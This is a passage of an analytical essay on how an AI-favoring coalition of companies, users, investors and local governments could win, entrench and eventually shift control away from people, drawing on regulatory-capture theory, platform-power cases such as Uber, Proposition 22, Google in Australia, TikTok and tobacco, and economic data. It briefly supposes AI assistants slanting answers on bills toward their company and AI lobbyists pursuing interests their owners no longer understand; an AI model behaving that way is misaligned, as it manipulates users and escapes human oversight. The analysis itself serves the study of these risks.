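If companies could buy policy cheaply with campaign contributions, they should contribute far more than they do. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) examines this puzzle, which the economist Gordon Tullock first posed in 1972. Candidates, parties and political organizations raised about $3 billion for the 2000 US elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. Defense firms and their employees gave $13.2 million, and the government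 bought $134 billion of goods from the industry. Forty percent of the 500 largest US companies had no committee for making political donations.

One estimate that Ansolabehere and colleagues cite implies that $192,000 in contributions saved a sugar program in 1985 that was worth more than $5 billion to producers over five years. If politicians had valued a dollar of national welfare 50 times as much as a dollar of contributions (a = 50), that sum could have compensated them for less than $4,000 of harm to the country. Either politicians cared much less about welfare in this case, or something besides contributions saved the program. Sugar growers also have votes and employees, and a few members of Congress focus mainly on sugar.

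Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether donations changed how members of Congress voted. In three out of four tests, donations either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor. They then ran their own test with a business group's ratings of House members from 1978 to 1994. An extra $60,000 from corporate committees moved a member's rating by at most 2 points out of 100, while replacing a member with someone from the other party moved it by more than 30. When they compared each member only with the same member at other times, the effect of donations disappeared.

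"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" argues that giving money to politicians is mostly a form of participation, like giving to charity. About 21 million people gave an average of $115, and few of them could have expected anything personal in return. Since candidates can raise money from so many people, no single industry has much hold over them.

This should make us cautious about assuming that a large donation from an AI company buys policy. But the study's main evidence concerns recorded votes, and a company may care more about a definition deep in a bill, or about a bill that never reaches a vote. The study also predates super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. The threat of such spending might change what a legislator proposes, and if the legislator gave in, this influence would leave no record. Politicians may also favor an industry without being paid, because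 they fear losing its jobs or angering its customers.

### When is it capture?

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a demanding standard for showing that an industry has captured a policy. An investigator must first state what the public interest requires, in terms that other people can dispute. The investigator must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry sought this change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. People often call a policy captured just because an industry likes it, which does not meet this standard.

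The last requirement is the hardest to meet. If a legislature weakens an AI bill after six companies object, it might have done so because of their lobbying, because a university pointed out the same drafting error, or because the governor never liked the bill. Timing alone can't show which explanation is right, so a researcher would need drafts, letters or testimony that connect particular changes to particular requests.

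Carpenter and Moss also describe corrosive capture, which weakens regulation or keeps it from working. This kind is the most relevant to AI because the scenario mainly concerns companies and users who want fewer restrictions. Some AI companies, however, might want what Stigler's airlines wanted, a strong regulator that would keep competitors out.

In the invented triage case, policy clearly moved away from what the health department had first said the public needed. But the objections came from hospitals and patients, who had their own reasons, and not from the regulated vendor. Unless the vendor had organized them, the case would fail the test for capture. So a country could lose control through an AI-favoring coalition without any regulatory capture, and investigators who looked only for capture might miss it.

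### How the AI scenario differs from capture

In ordinary capture, a few firms gain and the public loses, usually without noticing. Sugar quotas, for example, have little support outside the sugar business. AI companies' customers, by contrast, can gain a great deal from the product and may do so even while worrying about it, so the same person could both gain and lose from a rule. This makes the coalition larger than an industry lobby and makes it harder to argue that it is acting against the public.

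In regulatory capture, the regulated industry does most of the organizing. In the AI scenario, hospitals, schools, investors and AI-rights advocates could act separately, and some of them might dislike the AI companies. A scandal that ruined the companies' reputation might do little to reduce a hospital's support for AI.

Captured regulation can last for decades, but governments sometimes reverse it. Congress ended the airlines' protection from new competitors in 1978, seven years after Stigler wrote about it, and loosened the rules on trucking in 1980. Both industries had fought to keep their privileges. Peltzman's and Becker's theories can explain some of this deregulation, because the waste had become large and there was less profit left to protect.

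A privilege is harder to revoke once its current holders have paid for it. Tullock described this trap in 1975 using taxi licenses. When a city limits the number of taxis, the first owners get a windfall. Later owners buy their licenses at full price and make only an ordinary living, but they defend the limit because they would be ruined if the city let everyone drive a taxi. A pension fund that buys AI shares at a price that assumes light regulation is in much the same position.

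Even so, after the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, customers could still fly and people still knew how to start an airline, so the country had what it needed for the reversal. In the AI scenario, the people who could do the work without AI might be gone. Theories of capture explain the part of entrenchment that comes from people resisting a reversal, but not the part that comes from losing the ability to carry one out.

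These theories say almost nothing about how control could pass from people to AI, because capture leaves executives and owners in control. A captured airline regulator, for example, served airlines that people still ran. Every bidder in Grossman and Helpman's model has its own interests and acts on them. If owners no longer understood what their AI lobbyists were asking for, the model would still predict a policy, but the prediction would reflect interests other than the owners'.

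### What AI might change

AI could make it much easier to organize. If an AI assistant could read a bill, explain how it affected you and draft a letter in two minutes, a $77 stake might be reason enough to take part. This would help large groups most, because five companies with billions at stake never had much trouble organizing. Parents worried about chatbots could benefit as much as people who like them. But officials might learn to ignore letters that take no effort to write, and then the advantages of money and personal contacts would return.

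Unlike their opponents, the companies can reach their supporters through the product itself. Olson's medical association had to persuade doctors to join before it could lobby for them. An AI company already has its users' attention, often daily, and could tell all of them about a bill within an hour. In principle, this makes it an ideal by-product lobby. But users didn't sign up to join a campaign, and some would resent being drawn into one. They may also want things the company doesn't, such as privacy or lower prices.

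AI could also change how well money persuades voters. Grossman and Helpman's later work, *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics* (1994), describes parties that need both votes and campaign money. Informed voters judge parties partly by their policies, while advertising can sway uninformed ones. In the version that Gawande and colleagues use, *a* falls when there are more uninformed voters or when each campaign dollar sways more of them. If a dollar became twice as persuasive, *a* would halve. A government with an *a* of 1.5 would have kept the invented safety rule, but at 0.75 the companies could pay it to drop the rule.

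Gawande and colleagues found some support for this across countries. Governments put less weight on welfare where, by the study's measure, television advertising swayed voters more cheaply. But countries differ in many other ways, and television advertising is a rough guide to AI. The formula also implies that *a*, the weight on welfare, would rise if AI systems explained policies honestly to anyone who asked, because fewer voters would be uninformed.

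The most important change may be that people's stakes in AI grow as they use it. Suppose legislators propose the safety rule when nobody depends on AI, then put it off for ten years. By then, 100 million of the 260 million adults have arranged their work around AI services that the rule would interrupt, and each would lose $120 a year. That adds $12 billion a year to the rule's cost. The rule would have raised welfare by $10 billion a year when it was first proposed, but would now lower it by $2 billion a year.

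A government that cared only about total welfare would have passed the rule at first but would reject it now, so the companies no longer need to pay anybody. The other 160 million adults, who are a majority, would still gain $77 each from the rule, but the coalition would defeat them. An economist who measured a, the weight the government places on welfare, would find nothing wrong with the government.

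This is the closest the standard model comes to the AI scenario, and it links growth to both winning and entrenchment. But it depends on the interruption being costly. If companies could meet the rule with a software update, or if the government phased it in over several years, most of the $12 billion might disappear. The rule's benefits might also grow with use, since a fault does more damage in a system that 100 million people depend on than in one nobody uses.

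### Professions that AI threatens

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) makes almost the opposite prediction about who would capture AI regulation. Ball accepts that AI companies could influence a regulator, but points out that AI also threatens schools and universities, health care, finance, law and the media, which are some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A single federal AI regulator would give all of them one place to seek limits on AI. They could ask it to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball cites a Nevada Senate bill as an example.

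Ball uses this to argue for private oversight. Developers would volunteer for inspection by competing, government-approved private bodies, and would get protection from some lawsuits in return. This may not reduce capture, because inspectors who compete for AI companies' business have a reason to please them. Ball acknowledges the risk and includes safeguards against it. His prediction about the professions doesn't depend on whether this proposal would work.

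Olson's theory supports the prediction. Doctors and lawyers have long been organized, with associations, dues and licensing boards. Each member could lose a career, while a typical patient or client would save a modest amount from cheaper AI services. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist who edited *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), expected lasting conflict when both the costs and the benefits of a policy fall on organized groups, because each side watches the other. Capture is more likely when only one side is organized. If Ball is right about which groups will take part, AI policy will look more like a long fight between industries than like sugar quotas.

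The professions may be less united than this suggests. A law firm's partners could profit from software that replaces junior lawyers. Hospitals might buy AI systems over their nurses' objections, and a university could replace teaching assistants with AI while its professors petitioned against it. The professions might also lose strength over time, since their associations would collect less in dues as membership fell. They would then be strongest early on, when AI has taken little of their work and they have less reason to fight it.

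A rule that protects a profession's income may not protect human control. A doctor who has to sign 200 AI diagnoses a day will probably stop reading them. But even a rule made for selfish reasons could have a useful side effect if it kept enough people in training. The invented hospital network, for example, no longer had nurses who could sort patients when it wanted to switch its system off.

Stigler's trucking example suggests that both predictions could come true, one after the other. The railroads got states to limit trucks in the early 1930s, but trucking kept growing. By the 1960s, federal rules protected the established trucking companies by keeping new truckers out.

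## Historical cases: industries that turned customers and workers into political allies

The trucking industry's most useful allies in the 1930s were farmers who had come to rely on trucks. Technology companies have since sought the same protection from their customers, whom they can reach all at once by phone. They have had mixed success, as has the tobacco industry, which had decades longer to try. These cases provide evidence mainly about victory, some about growth and entrenchment, and none about transfer, because people ran every company involved.

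### Influence that comes from being useful

Political scientists have long described two sources of business influence. Instrumental power comes from lobbying, donations and contacts, while structural power comes from politicians' fear of losing investment and jobs. A governor who drops a tax because a carmaker might build its next plant elsewhere is responding to structural power, even if the carmaker never lobbied against the tax.

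Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, describe another kind of business power, which they call platform power. It comes from politicians' fear of angering consumers who rely on a company's service. Google and Facebook employ relatively few people, and nobody expects a new rule to stop them from investing in their own products. Politicians hesitate to regulate these companies because they don't want voters to blame them for a worse search engine. A company may not have to do anything to benefit from this fear, though it can also ask its users to complain.

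A company can turn its customers into political allies only if they both rely on it and like it. People rely on their electricity company but don't love it, so they are glad when the state limits its prices. They may love Lego, but they could manage without it. Culpepper and Thelen argue that people both rely on Amazon and like it.

Platform companies often get their way because their users want the same thing, whereas in the usual account of business power, business blocks a policy that most people want. This fits the victory link badly, since a politician who leaves a popular service alone may simply be representing the voters. The companies' influence is troubling when people want a service's harms limited but speak up only when the service itself is at risk.

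One of the two weaknesses that Culpepper and Thelen identify in platform power is that events can split users from the company. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that US intelligence agencies were collecting data through the big platforms, and the outrage helped strengthen a European privacy law that had attracted little public attention until then.

An issue can also make people think as citizens rather than consumers. When Uber came to Denmark, the country's largest union hired a comic actor to play "Poul Uberman", whose colleagues and mother-in-law kept pointing out that Uber was undermining the welfare state. The videos got 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Danes began to discuss Uber as a question of who pays tax, and the company left in 2017. In an interview with Good Authority, Thelen says such campaigns are harder to run in the United States, where unions are weak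 and fewer consumers belong to one.

To be useful political allies, users also have to vote where the company is being regulated. Airbnb's guests in New York mostly lived elsewhere, so they were little help when hotel unions, tenants and housing advocates there joined forces against the company.

### Uber in New York

In July 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, backed a plan to limit the growth of for-hire vehicles to 1 percent for a year while the city studied traffic, according to DNAinfo (2015). Digiday (2015) reports that Uber responded with a pop-up in its app that showed riders what it said the service would look like under the cap and encouraged them to email the mayor.

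WNYC's *To Fight City Hall, Uber Plays to Race* reports that Uber also used older methods, including mailers, automated calls to voters in important council districts, and television ads arguing that the cap would hurt nonwhite riders and drivers. The ads also pointed out that the yellow-taxi industry was one of the mayor's largest donors. Uber spent $3 million on the ads, according to Fox Business' *Despite truce, fallout from Uber deal keeps tensions high*. The council speaker told de Blasio that she had the votes to pass the cap but was losing support. The next day the city set the cap aside for a four-month study, and Uber agreed to hand over ride data and contribute to public transit.

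It is hard to tell how much the riders' emails mattered, because the ads ran at the same time and a tabloid credited the state's governor with the result. Bradley Tusk, who planned Uber's campaign, explained the result more simply in Quartz's *Seven questions for the strategist who orchestrates Uber's political victories*, saying that Uber had a good product and was replacing a bad one, and that the taxi industry was a special interest people disliked. He warned other start-ups that their customers might not rally the same way.

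Three years later Uber tried again and lost. The number of ride-hailing vehicles in the city had grown from about 12,600 to about 80,000 (Herskovitz, 2018, *New York City Votes to Cap Uber, Lyft Vehicle Licenses*). Uber emailed nearly 5 million New Yorkers to warn of higher prices and longer waits. The council still voted 39 to 6 to freeze new vehicle licenses for a year (Fleishman, 2018, *New York Freezes Ride-Sharing Vehicles, Orders Minimum Wage for Uber, Lyft Drivers*).

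By then several yellow-cab drivers had killed themselves as their incomes fell, which made it much harder to present the taxi trade as a greedy monopoly. The council also ordered minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers, so Uber's own drivers stood to gain from the package. Uber's political position had worsened even though its service had grown enormously, so growth doesn't guarantee political success.

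The freeze gave New York back the ability to stop further growth, but it didn't take any of the 80,000 cars off the road, and the city gave up on removing them. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, a 2018 article on Uber in the United States, describes a wider pattern in which a newcomer ignores the existing rules and politicians later write separate ones for it.

### Proposition 22

In California, ride-hailing companies mobilized workers as well as customers. A state law had made it hard for companies such as Uber and Lyft to treat drivers as independent contractors, who lack most of an employee's rights. The companies put Proposition 22 on the November 2020 ballot to exempt themselves, and in return offered drivers an earnings floor and some help with health insurance. Six weeks before the election, only 39 percent of likely voters supported the measure in a poll cited by the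 Los Angeles Times' *How Uber and Lyft persuaded California to vote their way* (2020), but it passed with 58 percent of the vote.

The companies' campaign for Prop 22 had $204 million, against about $16 million for the unions opposing it. The companies threatened to leave the state if they lost and sent messages through their apps to customers and drivers, as Melley (2020) reported in *Uber, Lyft spend big, win in California vote about drivers*. At times Uber drivers had to tap "Yes on Prop 22" or "OK" before they could pick up rides, according to LAist's *Prop 22 Passes*. A lawsuit alleged that such messages were coercive, but a judge refused on free-speech grounds to stop them, Courthouse News reports. The campaign said more than 120,000 drivers had signed up to support it.

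Support for California's Proposition 22 was strongest in rural counties far from the apps' main markets, such as Shasta and Glenn, where about 70 percent voted yes. San Francisco, where Uber had its headquarters, voted 60 percent no. If reliance on the apps had decided the election, we would expect something closer to the reverse. County results can't show how individual riders voted, and rural counties are generally more conservative, but advertising and dislike of regulation seem to explain the pattern better than reliance does. Undecided voters usually reject ballot measures to keep things as they are, and the pollster Mark DiCamillo pointed out that this time a yes vote did that.

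The measure passed by 58.6 to 41.4 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *California Supreme Court upholds proposition affirming Uber drivers as independent contractors* (2024), but that doesn't settle whether the coalition won against what most people wanted. In preliminary results from a survey of 23,500 people who had voted by mail, 40 percent of yes voters said their vote was ensuring drivers a livable wage. If the survey was representative, those voters made up about 23 percent of the electorate, and the measure would have failed if roughly nine of those 23 points had gone the other way. Some of them may have understood the measure and thought its earnings floor was enough. But a coalition can win against what most people want by persuading some of them that they are voting for something else.

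The measure is also difficult to change. Legislators can amend it only with a seven-eighths vote, and only in ways that further its purpose, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Supreme Court Upholds App-Based Driver Worker Classification Statute*. Voters could repeal it with another ballot measure, though they would presumably face another $200 million campaign. In 2025 the unions got part of what they wanted by bargaining, though the drivers remained contractors. Uber and Lyft stopped opposing a bill to let drivers unionize, and in exchange the state agreed to lower the companies' insurance costs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Lyft Drop Opposition to California Driver Union Bill* (2025).

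### Google in Australia

Google had an even more dependent public in Australia, where it handled at least 94 percent of online searches, according to Daily Maverick's *Google threatens to remove search in Australia as spat escalates* (2021). The government wanted to make Google and Facebook pay publishers for news. In August 2020 Google put a yellow warning triangle on its search pages with the message "The way Aussies use Google is at risk", according to CJR's *Google plays hardball in Australia over news payment law* (2020). The warning linked to an open letter saying the law would make search "dramatically worse". Google also wrote to YouTubers about what the law could do to them.

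The competition regulator replied that Google's letter misinformed the public. It said Google wouldn't have to charge anyone for search unless it chose to (Cheik-Hussein, 2020, *'Fake News'*). A think tank published its own letter to Google, signed "from Australians", which accused the company of bullying. In January 2021, Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia (DW, 2021, *Google threatens to block search engine in Australia*). The prime minister, Scott Morrison, said that Australia made its own rules and didn't respond to threats. Google had wanted people to think about their search results, but its threat let Morrison talk about who governs Australia instead.

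Parliament passed the law that February. Microsoft had supported it and offered its own search engine, Bing, as a replacement for Google's. This made voters less afraid of Google's threat to leave, and Google had more to lose by carrying it out. Google stayed and signed payment deals with large publishers.

However, the government made one important concession after Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week. Ministers changed the bill so that a company could avoid the binding rules by making enough deals voluntarily. Briefly withdrawing a service may have achieved more than asking users to defend it.

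### TikTok's call to Congress

On March 7, 2024, TikTok showed many of its American users a notice in the app urging them to stop a shutdown. Users could enter their postal code and press a button to call their representative. A House committee was about to vote on a bill that would force TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned from US app stores. TikTok had about 170 million American users, and so many called that some congressional offices turned off their phones. Staff reported that some callers were children and some didn't know what they were calling about.

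The committee approved the bill that day by 50 votes to 0. The full House passed it six days later by 352 to 65, and it became law in April.

Supporters of the bill said the notice had proved their point. They feared that a company answerable to a foreign government could steer American politics, and they had just watched it direct a flood of calls to Congress. This is the clearest example of an appeal to users strengthening the other side's argument. Still, the committee would very likely have approved the bill without the calls, since it already had sponsors from both parties and members had just received a classified briefing. The vote was also unanimous, so we can't tell from it how many minds the calls changed.

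TikTok's users got more of what they wanted after the law passed. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, and TikTok was unavailable for about half a day. President Biden left enforcement to his successor, President Trump, who credited the app with helping him reach young voters. Trump postponed enforcement repeatedly until TikTok's owners completed a deal for a new US joint venture in January 2026. The company's campaign had failed, but politicians were still reluctant to be responsible for taking the app away. Culpepper and Thelen describe platform power as working mostly through that reluctance.

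### How the tobacco coalition lost

American cigarette makers had a broad political coalition. In 1965 about 42 percent of adults smoked. Growers depended on federal price supports, which members of Congress from states such as North Carolina and Kentucky defended. State governments collected cigarette taxes. After the surgeon general reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, Congress required warning labels but repeatedly exempted tobacco from new consumer-safety laws.

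The tobacco industry also tried to organize smokers. In 1993 Philip Morris funded the National Smokers Alliance, which claimed some 3 million members. A year later tobacco companies spent about $18 million on a California ballot measure that would have replaced strict local smoking rules with a weaker statewide law. As with Proposition 22, the campaign presented the measure as a protection for the people it would disadvantage. About 71 percent of voters rejected it after opponents publicized who was paying for it, which suggests that outspending the other side isn't enough if voters distrust the company.

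The tobacco coalition broke up for several reasons. Evidence on secondhand smoke showed that smoking harmed other people, such as waitresses and flight attendants, and gave nonsmokers their own reason to organize. Leaked company documents showed that executives had known far more about the dangers than they admitted, so many smokers came to be seen as victims of the industry. Smokers were also never very loyal to the industry, since most wanted to quit.

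The states changed sides to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. Starting with Mississippi in 1994, they sued the tobacco companies, which moved the fight from legislatures to courts. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Congress ended the growers' price supports in 2004 with a buyout of about $10 billion, which the companies funded. In 2009, 45 years after the surgeon general's report, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco.

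The settlement also gave the states a new stake in the industry. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond to appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. More than thirty states asked the court for a smaller bond. Governments that came to rely on fines or special taxes from AI companies could defend those companies in a similar way.

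Tobacco shows that a large, well-funded coalition can lose its customers, suppliers and political allies. But this happened slowly, and millions of people died while the coalition was losing support. The reversal was also easy in practical terms, because a country that stops smoking doesn't have to relearn how to do anything.

### When users help, and what the cases can't show

Mobilized users seem to help a company most when a rule would visibly worsen a service they like, and when the company can portray its opponents as a rival industry protecting itself. Uber had both advantages in 2015 but had lost much of the second by 2018. Users help less when the decision-maker doesn't need their votes. In 2015 Facebook asked Indians to support a free but restricted internet service, and backed the appeal with a $45 million publicity campaign. The telecoms regulator complained that Facebook was turning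 a consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll", and ruled against it. Culpepper and Thelen expect courts and competition authorities to be the most lasting check on platform companies because these bodies don't need users' votes.

Appeals to users backfire when the appeal itself attracts the public's attention. TikTok's notice and Google's yellow triangle both drew attention to how much influence a company could have over its users. An industry whose product few voters care about can avoid that problem by spending money on elections instead, as the crypto industry did through its super PAC.

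These patterns come from a handful of famous fights, so they can't establish a success rate. Culpepper and Thelen say that platform power is too recent for a systematic test. *Platforms' regulatory disruptiveness and local regulatory outcomes in Europe* notes that most studies look at single cases or compare a few exceptional ones. Companies also tend to be in trouble already when they call on their users. Many of those fights would go badly whatever the users did, so the losses may make mobilization look less effective than it is.

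Studying votes may also understate platform power. If that power works mainly by discouraging politicians from proposing rules, its greatest successes leave no vote to study. But an absence of rules could also mean that nobody wanted them. Many companies also simply comply, though a quiet change to Uber's app in Berlin gets less attention than a loud campaign in New York. Valdez (2022), in *The politics of Uber*, found that platform firms have often adapted to local regulations while continuing to challenge them, so their services differ from place to place.

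### How far AI assistants fit the pattern

Daily use and a direct channel to users matter most for platform power, and AI assistants have both. A company could also use that channel less conspicuously than TikTok did with its banner. If a user asked an assistant about a new bill and the answer favored the company's position, the user might never notice.

People can switch AI assistants more easily than Australians could leave Google, so a rule that affected only one AI company might anger few people. If a rule affected all of them, users would have no alternative, and the companies would have a reason to campaign together, as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash did in California. Users' dependence should therefore protect AI in general better than it protects any one developer. However, some users are attached to a particular chatbot and have protested when its developer changed or retired it.

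A bigger difference is that AI can threaten its users' own jobs. Most Uber riders had never driven a taxi, so they could enjoy cheap rides while other people lost income. An accountant may like her AI assistant but suspect that it will replace her. The Danish union needed a comic actor to make riders think about more than the fare, but layoffs alone might make AI users think about more than its benefits to them. Fear of losing work could also make people more dependent on AI, because a freelancer whose competitors all use it can't easily give it up.

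Peltzman's theory suggests that cheap safeguards would pass more easily than a power to stop a product, and users' reactions should widen that gap. Users would hardly notice a requirement that developers report accidents, but they would notice immediately if their assistant stopped working. Platform power would therefore be strongest against a shutdown, the measure a government would need most if it were trying to take control back.

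## Economic data: who depends on AI spending

If a government switched off AI assistants, their users would notice at once, and many people who have never used one would later lose part of their pension, construction work or county funding for schools. Economic data can measure these losses, so the data provide direct evidence about growth and partial evidence about entrenchment.

### How large is the build-out?

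American companies spend about $840 billion a year on data centers and the computers and communications equipment in them, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). That is roughly 2.5 percent of US output, already a larger share than the telecom boom reached in the late 1990s. Goldman Sachs counts only the increase in AI hardware spending since 2022, which it puts at $697 billion, or 2.1 percent of output, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

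Economists disagree much more about how far this spending has raised gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces. Most of the disagreement comes from imports. If a company in Ohio buys $100 million of servers made in Taiwan, statisticians add $100 million to US investment and subtract the same amount for the import, so the purchase doesn't change GDP.

Estimates of AI's contribution to growth in 2025 varied widely, depending on how economists treated the subtraction of imports. Furman, who teaches at Harvard, calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software made up 92 percent of growth in the first half of the year. Goldman Sachs put AI's contribution for the whole year at basically zero, Gizmodo reported. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, got 50.2 percent for the year to the second quarter of 2026, using a broad measure of technology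 investment without subtracting imports.

Three Federal Reserve economists, Soto, Thieu and Allen, estimate that AI-related spending added 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, but only 0.14 points after (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026 it added 0.73 points even after subtracting imports, about a third of that quarter's growth. They warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) that the national accounts have no separate line for AI, so the estimate includes things like ordinary office computers.

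AI's share of growth is also a poor measure of dependence because it depends on how the rest of the economy is doing. The economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to a chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. AI contributed 0.14 points, which was most of that quarter's growth but a fifth of what AI added three months later. In the third quarter of 2026, growth reached 4.3 percent, and Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that AI-related investment and imports were about equally large.

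Furman later asked the better question of how different the economy would be without the boom. He used the Federal Reserve's economic model and assumed that imports made up 75 percent of data-center spending above its earlier trend. In the model, the build-out alone had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the boom had raised GDP by 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If both the build-out and the share-price gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second, which would be unpleasant but well short of a recession. Furman acknowledges that this is one model, but the results suggest that a government could restrict AI with less harm to the economy than the investment figures imply.

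Imports also matter for the coalition. The workers who assembled the servers in Taiwan can't vote in US elections, but a large group of American shareholders can still profit from those servers.

### Retirement savings

Ten companies make up about 39 percent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, and the five largest, all technology companies, make up 29 percent. *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) points out that a worker with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index has $29,000 in those five companies. Many Americans save for retirement through a workplace account called a 401(k). About two-thirds of those who do so with Fidelity, a large provider, keep all their 401(k) savings in a fund that adjusts its mix of investments to their retirement date, so most of them probably never chose to invest in AI.

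Lee (2026) argues that these savings make it politically difficult to regulate the big technology companies, since any rule that lowered their value would also hurt savers. If a strict AI law cut the value of the five largest companies by a fifth, the worker with $100,000 would lose $5,800.

But savers lose that much in ordinary market swings. In November 2026 the index closed 11.6 percent below its October record, a paper loss of $11,600 for the same worker. Days later the chipmaker Nvidia gained about $950 billion in value after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, returned to the job he had just resigned. Amid such swings, a saver would struggle to tell how much a law had cost her. Most voters also have little or no stake in the market, since the Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the stock that households hold.

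Share prices could still plausibly cause entrenchment, because people who bought late in the boom are like Tullock's taxi owners, who paid high prices for their licences and would lose money if the limit on licences were lifted.

### Builders and their towns

Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work tied to data centers employs 319,000 more people than the usual trend in construction since 2022 would predict, up from its June estimate of 212,000. Sen (2026), in *The AI Buildout Is Now What's Powering the Job Market*, found that essentially all the net job growth in construction and manufacturing this year came from four industries tied to data centers, utilities and similar projects.

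Some of these people would have had other work without the boom. Spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13 percent over the past year after adjusting for costs, and spending on factories fell 22 percent, according to Furman. So the boom has created fewer than 319,000 jobs on net, but it may have made workers more dependent on AI spending, because an electrician who could once choose between a warehouse, an office block and a car plant now has fewer alternatives to the data center.

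Data center construction jobs last only until the building is finished, so construction workers have a stake in the next data center but hardly any in those already built. They could be strong allies against a freeze on building but indifferent to a rule about what the finished machines may do.

Local governments have a longer-lasting stake. Loudoun County in Virginia, outside Washington, has more than 250 data centers. They will pay the county about $1.3 billion in tax this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). That is around $3,000 for each of the county's roughly 440,000 residents, which makes Loudoun a good test of whether money from AI can win a community's loyalty.

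So far, tax revenue from data centers hasn't won over everyone in Virginia. Tom's Hardware's *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building* reports that the county has started to limit construction as residents object. Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, reports that the state approved the country's first statewide tax on the electricity data centers use but kept a tax incentive for them worth about a billion dollars. Opponents argue that such exemptions cost more than the property taxes bring in. Even if they are right, the county could still gain while the state loses, because the county collects the property tax and the state gives up much of the exempted revenue.

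Loudoun's limits on new data centers are good evidence that a fiscal stake in the industry doesn't by itself decide a county's policy. They are weaker evidence against entrenchment, because the county can refuse new data centers and keep the income from existing ones, whereas closing those would leave a gap in its budget. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) describes a county already facing an eventual slowdown in that income.

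### Businesses that use AI

A quarter of US workplaces used AI in late 2026, including more than 60 percent of those in computing and publishing, according to the Census Bureau survey that Lichtenberg cites. These customers may be the most important part of the coalition because they might lose the ability to work without AI.

There is little sign yet that many firms have lost the ability to work without AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, 2026) found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. But adoption surveys can't show the dependence that matters most. A law firm that uses AI to tidy up its emails and a hospital that has stopped training nurses to sort patients because AI does it would both report using AI. To measure entrenchment, a survey would have to ask how long the firm could operate if the system went down,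 and whether it still employs anyone who could do the work.

### People who lose work

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The count includes only announced cuts, so it misses every job that a company quietly left unfilled. The figure of 319,000 construction jobs is an estimate relative to a trend. Because the two figures measure different things, comparing them doesn't show whether AI has produced more winners than losers.

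Companies' explanations for job cuts also seem to change faster than the technology. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October, though AI did not get worse at office work in between. Some employers may have cited AI in May because it was a respectable excuse, and others may have switched to a more acceptable explanation by October.

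AI's effects on employment are probably easier to see in hiring than in layoffs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the same researchers put employment in this group 19 percent below that of its peers. Soto and colleagues also cite early evidence that AI affects young workers through slower hiring. Goldman Sachs finds weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, and estimated the net loss in June at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. Yet Carollo and colleagues judge the effects on the labor market so far to be small and somewhat mixed. These findings are compatible, because a serious problem for new graduates in a few occupations may barely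 change the national figures.

People hurt by a hiring freeze are hard to organize into a coalition against AI. Workers who are laid off together know each other and know who dismissed them, but a graduate who sends out eighty applications without getting a job can't tell whether the cause is AI, high interest rates or her own cover letter. A construction worker whose job depends on AI spending knows which project pays him. Under Olson's theory, this difference should help the AI-favoring coalition even if the losers outnumber the winners.

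This advantage might not last. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI could eventually displace one worker in 11, and thinks companies will save many of those layoffs for a recession. That would be roughly 15 million Americans, more than forty times the number of extra construction jobs, and many would lose their work at about the same time. If the forecast is right, deployment could increase the number of people with a reason to oppose AI much faster than the number who make a living building it.

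### How far the US government still needs its workers

According to the rentier-state argument, a government that relied on AI profits for revenue would have less reason to heed its citizens. Federal tax receipts give a rough measure of how close the United States is to that position. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the government collected about $5.24 trillion, including $2.66 trillion from individual income taxes, $1.75 trillion from payroll taxes and $0.45 trillion from corporate income taxes.

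Taxes on wages and individual income: (2.66 + 1.75) / 5.24 = 84 percent

Taxes on corporate profits: 0.45 / 5.24 = 9 percent

The first figure overstates the government's reliance on taxing wages, because people also pay individual income tax on dividends, investment gains and business profits. But if a third of that tax came from these sources, taxes on wages would still supply about two-thirds of federal revenue. Kuwait's government, by contrast, has typically drawn about nine-tenths of its revenue from oil.

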